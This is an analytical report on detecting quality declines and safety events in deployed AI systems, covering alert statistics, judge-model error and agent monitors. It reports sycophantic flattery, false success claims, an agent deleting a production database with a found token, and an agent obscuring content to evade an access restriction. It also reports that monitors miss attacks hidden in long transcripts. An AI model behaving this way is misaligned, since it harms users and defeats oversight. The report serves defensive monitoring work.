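Zhang, Schirmer and their colleagues worked with benchmark data, and Dubey with agents on constructed tasks, as is normal for the field. In a manuscript dated November 2026, Naveed and colleagues searched academic databases and the open web and found 94 relevant sources, of which 37 were academic and 57 were tool websites, preprints and similar material. Of the 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

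The 45 are mostly product websites. One vendor, Coralogix, says that more than 4,000 teams use its product, which is evidence of sales but not that the product finds problems. Evidence is weakest for generative AI monitoring, because vendors publish most of the material on it. The review could cover only published material, and companies may have good unpublished results. Still, a team choosing a product from this literature will usually find no measured precision, recall or detection delay for live systems.

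The review also suggests that researchers have concentrated on what they can do without labels. Nine sources report trouble distinguishing drift from normal variation and 18 offer ways to address it, while 15 report missing labels as a problem and eight address it. The most common complaint, from 31 sources, is the difficulty of finding which component caused a failure after an alert. Unclear ownership and missing skills come next, with 30.

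Nineteen sources propose improvements to alert thresholds, but Naveed and colleagues still list repeated and false alerts as unsolved problems, along with merging several alerts from one failure and separating urgent alerts from those that can wait. None of the statistics in this section identifies which alerts are urgent, since a CUSUM crossing its limit gives the same signal whether the extra wrong answers concern film recommendations or drug doses.

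## Gradual quality decline in 2025 and early 2026

A quality decline is a lasting drop in how well a system does its ordinary work, with no single dangerous event. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of three such declines in their own products. Both companies had tested for quality before release, and most of the test results looked normal or good. Much of the evidence of the declines came from users.

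### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company had measured before the release. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations looked mostly for harm a malicious user might do. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the update while OpenAI tracked their ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used the product. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

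None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test and released the model. It then monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

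The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added as a training signal for the update. OpenAI believes that adding these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. An alert on the share of positive ratings would have had the same weakness as the test, since flattery can raise that share. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

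This decline was also a safety problem. OpenAI reported that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes how the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

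Any one of some of those answers could cause serious harm on its own, though they came from the same change in tone as the harmless flattery. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 asked for advice during a personal crisis, that would be 50,000 people a week, too few to noticeably change an average quality score.

### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

On August 5, 2025, a bug at Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). These servers were configured for much longer inputs, and ordinary requests got worse answers there. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, and it reached the last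 cloud platform on September 18.

Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain Thai characters or a program might have an obvious syntax error. The other involved the compiler for Google's TPU chips and could exclude the most probable next word. It was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted from a company status notice that the model Claude Opus 4.1 gave degraded answers for 56.5 hours after a faulty rollout.

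Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and it released changes to small groups first. The evaluations didn't capture the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Users had complained since early August, but staff could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation. When complaints spiked on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy limits on reading user conversations slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic thanked users in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

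### Three changes to Claude Code

After these bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on its production systems. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, 2026, traces the next decline to three changes made outside the model servers, in its coding agent Claude Code and related products.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence, and it reversed the decision on April 7.

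A bug followed on March 26. When a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, to save computation. Instead it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and two unrelated internal changes made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

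Because of the clearing, requests also stopped matching the cached text that Anthropic keeps to avoid processing it twice. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Servers can count cache misses immediately, without grading any answers. An alert on cache misses in resumed sessions, split by client version, might have caught this quality problem before any judge model did.

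On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of the agent's messages. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. Staff later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

A small drop in quality is easy to miss. Suppose a model passes 70% of tasks before a change and 67% after it. If each version is tested on a different set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the drop. Testing both versions on the same tasks, several times each, makes the comparison more sensitive.

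Anthropic said it was ultimately able to find and fix the problems because users submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples. Willison (2026) observed that two months of complaints had real causes.

### How a fault disappears into the average

Anthropic did not publish how often misrouted requests produced bad answers. Assume that they failed 30% of the time, compared with 10% for healthy requests. If a is the share of requests affected, then

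failure rate for all traffic = 10% + a × (30% − 10%)

At a = 0.8%, the overall failure rate is 10.16%. At a = 16%, it is 13.2%.

To compare traffic before and after the fault, a team grades n answers from each period. The standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. When 0.8% of requests are affected, each group needs about 555,000 graded answers. When 16% are affected, it needs about 1,600. Comparing the faulty servers directly with healthy ones takes only about 60 from each.

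The difference between p₁ and p₂ shrinks in proportion to the affected share, and the formula squares that difference, so halving the share roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. A team that grades 500 answers a day would need about three years to collect 555,000. Even a CUSUM on the overall average would have to detect a rise of only 0.16 points.

If the team sampled answers at random and then sorted them by server, only four of the day's 500 answers would come from the faulty servers, so collecting 60 would take 15 days. The team needs to draw a fixed number from every server pool, including the small ones.

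### Alerts by server pool, version and client

The Anthropic cases suggest that quality alerts should cover each server pool, model version and client version, as well as the total. The routing bug affected particular servers, while the lost-reasoning bug depended on the client software and how long a session had been idle.

Each comparison also has to use similar requests. The servers in the routing case were meant for very long inputs, which may be harder to answer well, so comparing all their answers with those from other servers could produce a false alarm or hide a real fault. The useful comparison is between short requests on those servers and short requests elsewhere.

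Testing 20 pools at the 5% level produces about one false alarm per round even when every pool is healthy. Dividing the 5% by 20 solves this but raises the required sample from about 60 answers per pool to about 112. The total is about 2,240 answers, still far fewer than comparing all traffic requires.

A team can't list every combination of conditions in advance, a problem OpenAI's engineers faced when users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the decline didn't appear in the company's own use or its main product metrics. The team trained models to relate hourly user retention to details of each request, including the client version, operating system, server cluster and hardware, and ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Both methods showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, which the team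 removed. It also found several other small faults, but no single large one.

Output quality can depend as much on the type of task as on the server. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), researchers gave the same programming prompts to several Claude versions. Database and login functions remained stable, while tasks requiring structured data varied more. One version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. The test was small and manual, but it found changes that an overall correctness score would have hidden. One database function passed every check one day and failed a check the next day. The researchers suspected an infrastructure change, although randomness in the model's output could explain a single failure.

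Checks for a specific symptom largely avoid dilution because normal answers almost never show that symptom. Tibo describes a Codex bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. If unexpected languages normally appear in 0.01% of sessions, detecting a rise to 0.25% takes roughly 3,500 sessions per group, and a script can check all of them. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process after its own bug.

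Another inexpensive approach is to look for any change in the model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes sending a very short prompt every hour and recording the probabilities the model assigns to the first piece of its reply. Researchers monitored 189 model endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeated benchmark questions. A detected change may be harmless, so, like a drift alert, it is only a reason to start grading. The method also needs a separate probe for each server pool, because if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a single hourly probe would reach a faulty server only about once every five days.

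### When the grader is a model

The sample sizes above assume perfect grading. Judge models make mistakes, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the effect on the average score:

observed score = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In their main example q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, which makes the multiplier 0.6. If true accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the judge's score falls only from 84% to 78%. In the routing example, a difference reduced by the same multiplier would take three to four times as many graded answers to detect.

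| Comparison | True failure rates | Answers per group, perfect grading | Answers per group, this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% affected | 10% and 10.16% | 555,000 | 2.3 million |
| All traffic, 16% affected | 10% and 13.2% | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| Faulty servers and healthy servers | 10% and 30% | 60 | 180 |

Lee and colleagues correct the score by solving their equation for true accuracy, using a set of human-graded answers to estimate q₀ and q₁. The correction restores the size of the drop, but it also magnifies the random noise, so the alarm doesn't fire any sooner. When the judge's raw score is 30%, the correction also needs about 200 human-graded answers to give a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

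The correction remains valid when the failure rate changes, as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same, but a new model version can change them. Suppose true accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, while the new version's mistakes are more convincing and q₀ falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The judge's score is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 = 84% before the change and 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.5 = 84% after it. The share of wrong answers has risen from 10% to 15%, but no alert on the score can detect the increase. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends against using one calibration for several models by default. A team should recheck the judge against human grades after every model release, when it most wants to compare old scores with new ones.

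Judge models have particular trouble detecting when an agent falsely claims success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents on a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. An agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. Advani tested how well five judge models, with several prompts, could separate such cases from real successes. The best ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 83% on tasks it had not seen in training.

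Advani also reports that if reviewers look at the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. That comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test runs and only about 7% of the classifier's. When 45% of runs are bad, reviewing 10% of all runs can find at most 22% of the bad ones. The ranking scores are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on this proportion. Half of the runs the classifier flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms, and it did much worse when moved between airline and retail tasks without retraining.

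The judges rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that falsely claimed success. A release that makes an agent more confident could therefore raise its quality score even as the agent completes fewer tasks. Checking the database for the refund avoids this problem, and teams should do a similar check wherever a task leaves a record.

Measures that need no labels can be equally misleading. In one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, fell from 61% in the first five turns of a conversation to 8% in turns 81 to 100. Its score for answer stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. None of the early-warning signals passed the researchers' tests. The experiment may exaggerate the effect because it used an old model and artificial tasks,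 but any model that is consistently wrong will still score as stable.

### Burn rates on quality scores

If a team counts each graded answer as good or bad, it can apply the burn-rate rules for web services to quality. The rules will rarely page anyone. The share of bad answers cannot exceed 100%, so

highest possible burn rate = 1 / (1 − SLO)

With a 90% objective, the burn rate can't exceed 10, so the paging rule at 14.4 can never fire, just as for web services. With a 95% objective, the burn rate can reach 20, but the rule at 14.4 fires only if at least 72% of answers fail, and the slower paging rule at 6 only if at least 30% do.

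Now suppose that failures rise from 3% to 6% under the 95% objective. The burn rate goes from 0.6 to 1.2, which is below both paging rules and the ticket rule at 3. Only the three-day ticket rule applies, and it fires when the three-day average reaches 5%:

time to ticket = 72 hours × (5% − 3%) / (6% − 3%) = 48 hours

Google's formula for web services would give 60 hours, because it assumes no errors before the problem started. With 500 graded answers a day, chance could make the alert about half a day early or late.

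An imperfect judge's raw scores would distort this calculation. The judge from the earlier example would mark 11.8% of answers as failures when only 3% are wrong. A healthy system would then show a burn rate of 2.4, so the ticket would never close. The team has to correct the scores or choose an objective that allows for the judge's errors.

Small samples make the fast rules even less useful. At 500 graded answers a day, a one-hour window contains about 21 answers and a five-minute window contains one or two. Grading more answers would fix the sample size, but with an objective of 90% or 95%, most declines would still not reach the paging thresholds.

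Some products use a fixed threshold instead. Google Cloud's agent platform documentation, *Configure quality alerts*, includes an example alert for a task success score below 80%. The example averages the score each minute and fires only after the average has stayed below the threshold for 30 minutes. As with the hour-long delay for web services, a single minute back at or above the threshold restarts the count.

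Suppose a judge gives ten pass-or-fail grades a minute and true success falls to 60%. About 17% of minutes will still have at least eight passes by chance, so an alert that requires 30 consecutive minutes with fewer than eight passes will take about 24 hours to fire on average. If success falls only to 75%, the alert will practically never fire. Averaging all 300 grades over the half hour would be much more sensitive. Google Cloud's examples let the customer choose between a page and a ticket.

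### Complaints as an alert

User reports helped reveal all three declines, and older incident data suggest this is common. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Of the high-severity incidents studied in detail, 10.7% involved degraded answers.

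In generative AI services, reports from people were also less likely to be false alarms, at 6.6% compared with 11.0% for automated monitoring. In other services, automated monitoring had the lower rate, at 3.8% compared with 4.8% for people. However, nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and monitoring has probably improved since 2024.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them. The figure is a weak estimate of how often AI fails silently, because public incidents are not a representative sample and the paper's examples of AI failures include the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software.

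Users can notice a fault that barely changes average quality, because each of them sends many requests. Someone who sends 50 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a 33% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. In Anthropic's case, about 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than average.

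Dilution also affects complaint counts. Suppose a product receives 1,000 complaints a day, eight of them from servers that handle 0.8% of requests. If a fault triples the complaints from those servers, the total rises to 1,016, well within its normal daily variation of about 32. For those servers alone, the rise from eight to 24 is nearly six standard deviations. The team can detect this only if each report records which server produced the answer. The Codex team added that information to its feedback command during its investigation, which let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware.

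Even a thorough investigation can miss a fault that a user later finds. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch writes that a fault in how Codex started up reached users on October 1, 2025, and was still there after OpenAI's investigation that month. On January 8, 2026, johnzfitch reported the cause, with steps to reproduce the fault.

Complaints are still a biased measure. They can rise because people are using a product differently. Tibo noted that Codex users were connecting more tools, and that performance fell when long sessions were repeatedly condensed into summaries. Complaints can also understate a problem, as in the sycophancy case, because people are less likely to complain about an answer that flatters them. Complaint alerts therefore need to run alongside graded samples and tests for known behavioural problems.

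### Page or ticket?

The best argument for paging on quality scores is the number of people affected. If a product gives a million answers a day and its failure rate rises from 3% to 6%, it gives 30,000 more bad answers a day, or 20,000 during a 16-hour wait for the next working day. OpenAI changed its system prompt late on a Sunday to address the sycophancy problem, so it evidently thought the problem too serious to leave overnight.

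However, a page is worthwhile only if the person who answers it can reduce the harm before morning. In the routing case, Anthropic's staff needed days to find the cause after opening an investigation. An engineer woken by a lower average score, without knowing which component was at fault, would probably have achieved little overnight. H(now) and H(morning) in the paging inequality are then nearly equal, so even a large harm does not justify a page.

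Delay and uncertainty further weaken the case for paging. When an alert has taken 48 hours to fire, waiting another 16 hours adds a third to the harm from a steady decline. The alert may also reflect a change in the judge or in users' questions rather than worse answers. Tickets are therefore the better default for quality scores, provided someone owns them and investigates on the next working day. Otherwise, a complaint that nobody has connected to a server or a release can remain open for weeks.

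### When to escalate a decline

Some declines justify a page. The companies' accounts give no thresholds for paging, so the numbers here are examples for a team to test against its own data.

The size of a quality drop matters most within a slice. With a 95% objective, the burn rate reaches 6 when 30% of answers fail, and the product may then be close to unusable for the people affected. A team should page an engineer for this even if the slice is too small to change the overall score, as long as it contains enough graded answers to rule out chance. The engineer can often send traffic to other servers without knowing the cause.

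A fast decline is more urgent than a slow one of the same size. If failures jumped an hour ago, waiting 16 hours adds 16 times the harm done so far. A problem that is still spreading is even more urgent. In Anthropic's routing case, the affected share was 0.8% on August 5, rose after the change on August 29, and peaked two days later. A ticket opened at 0.8% should have become a page that weekend.

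High-stakes uses need their own, stricter objectives. Bajaj proposes separate failure budgets for critical decisions, customer-facing products, internal tools and experiments. With a 99.5% objective for questions about medication, a 3% failure rate is a burn rate of 6 and pages someone, though it would be normal under a 95% objective. A judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers would keep such an alert firing permanently, so the team would need a more precise judge or have a person quickly check the flagged answers before anyone is paged. If the answers could cause serious harm, as in the eating-disorder example, the team should treat them as safety events and not wait for an average to change.

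A smaller decline justifies paging an engineer after a recent release, because the engineer can roll the release back. A three-point decline with no known cause can wait until morning, but the same decline justifies a page if it appears two hours after an update, only among users who received it, and the system can't halt the rollout automatically.

This rule works only if the list of recent releases includes every change that can affect an answer. The faults in these cases came from a load-balancing adjustment, a compiler bug, a default setting and two sentences in a system prompt, as well as a new model version. If each alert lists the changes from the preceding days and the slices they affected, the on-call engineer can see at once whether there is a change to undo.

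## Safety alerts on single agent actions, late 2025 to spring 2026

A safety event is a single action or output that may cause serious harm by itself, such as unauthorized access to a system. Quality alerts rely on averages over many answers, which a single event barely changes. From late 2025, AI companies ran monitors over their agents' trajectories to find such events individually. Most published evidence concerns agents used by the companies' own staff, so it may not apply to customer products.

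### When one action is enough

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, gave its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to request the deletion. The token was valid, so Railway's servers carried out the request as they would for any script. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

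An alert on Railway's failed requests would not have fired, because the deletion succeeded. A burn-rate alert on agent runs would not have fired either. If a company's agents make 200,000 runs a day and one deletes a database, 0.0005% of runs are bad. Under a 99.9% objective, that is a burn rate of 0.005, and even the slowest ticket rule fires only when the burn rate reaches 1.

For conventional software, the decision to page someone depends on how much harm waiting would do. Applying that rule doesn't require a rate, so a single alert can justify a page if it is likely enough to be right and the harm will grow overnight.

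An on-call engineer could not have saved the PocketOS database in the nine seconds available. A page could only have helped with the response afterwards, such as stopping the agent, revoking the token and starting the recovery. Those steps can still matter a lot because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may do more damage while trying to repair it.

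Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that an internal Meta agent gave an engineer faulty guidance in March. The engineer's changes exposed sensitive company and user data to employees without authorized access. Meta treated it as a Sev-1 incident, and the exposure lasted about two hours. An alert after 30 minutes could have shortened the exposure by up to three-quarters. However, a monitor that examines only the agent's commands will miss a harmful step that a person carries out.

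### A spike of weaker signals

Some agent behaviour is worrying only when it happens often. For example, an agent that lacks permission for a step may look for another way to do it, and many such attempts do no damage. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, or fewer than 20 in every 200,000, contained an attempt to get round a restriction.

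Suppose a company normally sees 20 such attempts a day and today it sees 60. If the attempts are independent, the daily standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5, so today's count is almost nine standard deviations above normal. The cause is probably something many runs share, such as a new model version or a permission removed by mistake. The engineer should find and undo that change, since stopping one run would achieve little. A ticket is usually enough unless the attempts have begun to succeed.

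A single harmless fault can also produce a large number of alerts. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes 220 runs of a document-processing system on synthetic company data, which produced 10,453 findings. One monitor fired about 46 times in every run because the software applied an invoice template to every type of document. These alerts made up roughly 96% of the findings, and all were rated marginal in severity. Sorting by severity left about 2% of all findings for people to review.

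Weak signals can be more serious when they accumulate in one run. At OpenAI, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It obscured suspicious content and split a payload into small steps so that no single step looked wrong, before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. A monitor that judged each step alone might have raised no alert.

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has an auto mode, a customer feature that uses a classifier to check commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent first gets a chance to find a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to take over. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent taking only harmless actions would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions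 on average. Three blocks in a row are weaker evidence of a real problem, because an agent may retry nearly the same harmless command and be wrongly blocked again.

The team should be alerted the first time an agent takes a severe action, such as deleting a database, because waiting for a second deletion would mean losing another database.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

An alert about a dangerous command should indicate whether the user asked for it. If a user asks for help breaking into someone else's server, the response is to refuse and restrict the account, then preserve the evidence and check whether the person has other accounts. If the agent broke in on its own initiative, suspending the user's account would not fix the underlying problem, because other users' agents run on the same model. The team should instead stop the run, revoke the credentials the agent used, undo what it can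 and search for similar actions in other runs. The user can often help by explaining the task.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, or it may make an honest mistake, such as believing a shared resource is its own. Text in a file or on a web page may hijack it, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen this in practice.

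Blocking the action works for all four, so software can act before anyone knows the cause. The cause affects what people do next. After a prompt injection, the team has to find the malicious text and every other agent that read it, while an overeager agent may need clearer instructions. In the "Access is denied" case, OpenAI found that its own developer prompt had encouraged the behaviour. Rewriting the prompt reduced similar incidents but did not eliminate them.

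In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model scored customer sessions that a safety system had already flagged, rating the severity of the harm separately from how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

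### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

OpenAI described its monitor in a March 2026 post, *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) gives a detailed account of it. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, examines coding agents that OpenAI's employees use. These agents can reach some company systems, read the code of their own safeguards and, in some cases, try to change that code.

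The monitor reads the whole trajectory, including the developer's messages and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes while working). It assigns each suspicious run a category and a severity level, and people review only those runs. OpenAI argues that this limit protects employees' privacy.

Auto mode's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. Adding that text and the tool results made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions. But an agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent does anything harmful, and this classifier would miss it. Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary.

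In five months, OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, reserved for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model works towards a hidden goal. About 1,000 conversations reached moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. Two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, reviewed the moderate-severity conversations, a manageable load of about seven a day.

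Less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly from local or custom setups. If the total was 30 million runs, up to 30,000 could still have gone unexamined, and those setups may also have unusual permissions.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) calls the monitor's 30-minute figure both a "monitoring latency" and a "review latency", which could suggest that a person looks at the case within half an hour. Tarre says more specifically that the automated review happens within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, and that the monitor then alerts the teams. The figure therefore excludes the time people take to respond.

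The 30-minute figure also leaves out the time between an action and the end of the run. If an agent runs a harmful command ten minutes into a six-hour task, the alert may come 6 hours and 20 minutes after the command. Carlucci and colleagues question whether 30 minutes is fast enough given how quickly agents act. OpenAI acknowledges that a shorter delay would improve security and could eventually allow checks before an action happens.

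### How much the monitor misses

OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This is a weak test of recall, because employees report what they notice, such as a deleted file or an odd message, and those events are probably the easiest for a monitor to detect too. Employees and the monitor might both miss an agent that quietly weakened a security check. Even for the kind of event employees report, a small number of reports would leave recall uncertain. If there were 20 and the monitor caught them all, its recall could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

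The absence of highest-level alerts is also hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's recall. If the monitor detects 90% of such events, seeing no alerts in 30 million runs supports the claim that they happen less than once in about nine million runs, but if it detects only 10%, the bound is one in a million. Neither bound would hold if a scheming model hid from the monitor, which it might do. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

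*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. A purely random sample would rarely contain a very rare event. Suppose one run in 200,000 contains a serious event and the monitor misses 10% of these events. One run in two million would then contain a missed event, and a team that read 1,000 unflagged runs a day would need five and a half years, on average, to find one. The paper therefore recommends that the sample include types of case where the monitor is likely to fail.

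The alternative is to plant known attacks. OpenAI's monitor detected every attempt in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several ways. Anthropic's results for its internal monitors, published in April 2026, were more varied. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitors. The newer version of one monitor largely withstood 7.5 out of ten moderately difficult attack strategies (the half presumably marks a partial success), but it detected almost none of the attacks that used the most effective strategy.

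Long transcripts also lowered detection. On one hard benchmark, that monitor found 87% of attacks. When testers added a lot of harmless text before each attack, the figure fell to 63%, and with harmless text on both sides it fell to 32%. In normal use Anthropic runs the monitor many times during a long transcript, so the 32% figure probably overstates the problem.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

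Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 runs a day, which is also what 30 million runs in five months comes to. One run a day contains a serious event. The monitor has 90% recall and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless runs. Then

precision = (1 × 0.90) / (1 × 0.90 + 199,999 × 0.001) = 0.9 / 200.9 = 0.45%

About 200 false alerts arrive each day, and fewer than one alert in 200 is real. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time a day. The example's rate of one serious event in 200,000 runs is plausible. While monitoring Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unauthorized data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, or fewer than one in 500,000. A run contains many responses, so the rate per run could be higher.

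A second check can examine only the runs the first monitor flagged. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, two false alerts a day remain and precision rises to 29%. Recall falls from 90% to 81%, so with one serious event a day, the team misses about 69 a year instead of 37.

The 1% figure is optimistic. Auto mode's classifier has the same two-stage design, with a quick yes-or-no filter followed by slower reasoning about anything the filter flags. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 harmless actions by Anthropic employees, and both stages together blocked 0.4%, so the second stage kept 4.7% of the false alarms. It also raised the miss rate on 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%, so it kept 89% of the true alerts. With so few examples, the real miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

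| Checks on 200,000 runs a day | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 0.90 | 200 | 0.45% | 90% |
| With a second check, assumed rates | 0.81 | 2 | 29% | 81% |
| With a second check, rates from auto mode | 0.80 | 9.4 | 7.8% | 80% |

Even the last row may be too favourable. Auto mode's first stage flags many obviously harmless actions, which the second stage can easily clear. A first monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has excluded most of those, so its remaining false alarms are the confusing ones. If both stages use the same model, the second is also likely to repeat some of the first one's mistakes.

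Anthropic's internal monitoring also has a second stage. One of the first-stage monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic, and the second stage discarded 95% of those flags. Further ranking left about 30 summaries a week for a researcher to read. To test the second stage, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and four came through. Separately, the monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a person through this route. Anthropic thinks the second stage was probably too focused on the most dangerous kinds of misalignment.

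A team can send the events that the second check rejects to a ticket queue, grouped by type, and read a sample. The team then has some chance of finding wrongly rejected events, though late.

Sending every doubtful action to a person instead would probably work badly. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which Anthropic had replaced with a clearly dangerous one. Testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered more than 50 prompts rejected it only about 5% of the time. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but a reviewer who sees 200 false alerts for every real one has a similar problem.

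### Severity, reversibility and permissions

The cost-of-waiting rule can be rearranged to give the probability at which a team should page someone:

page if p > C / [H(morning) − H(now)]

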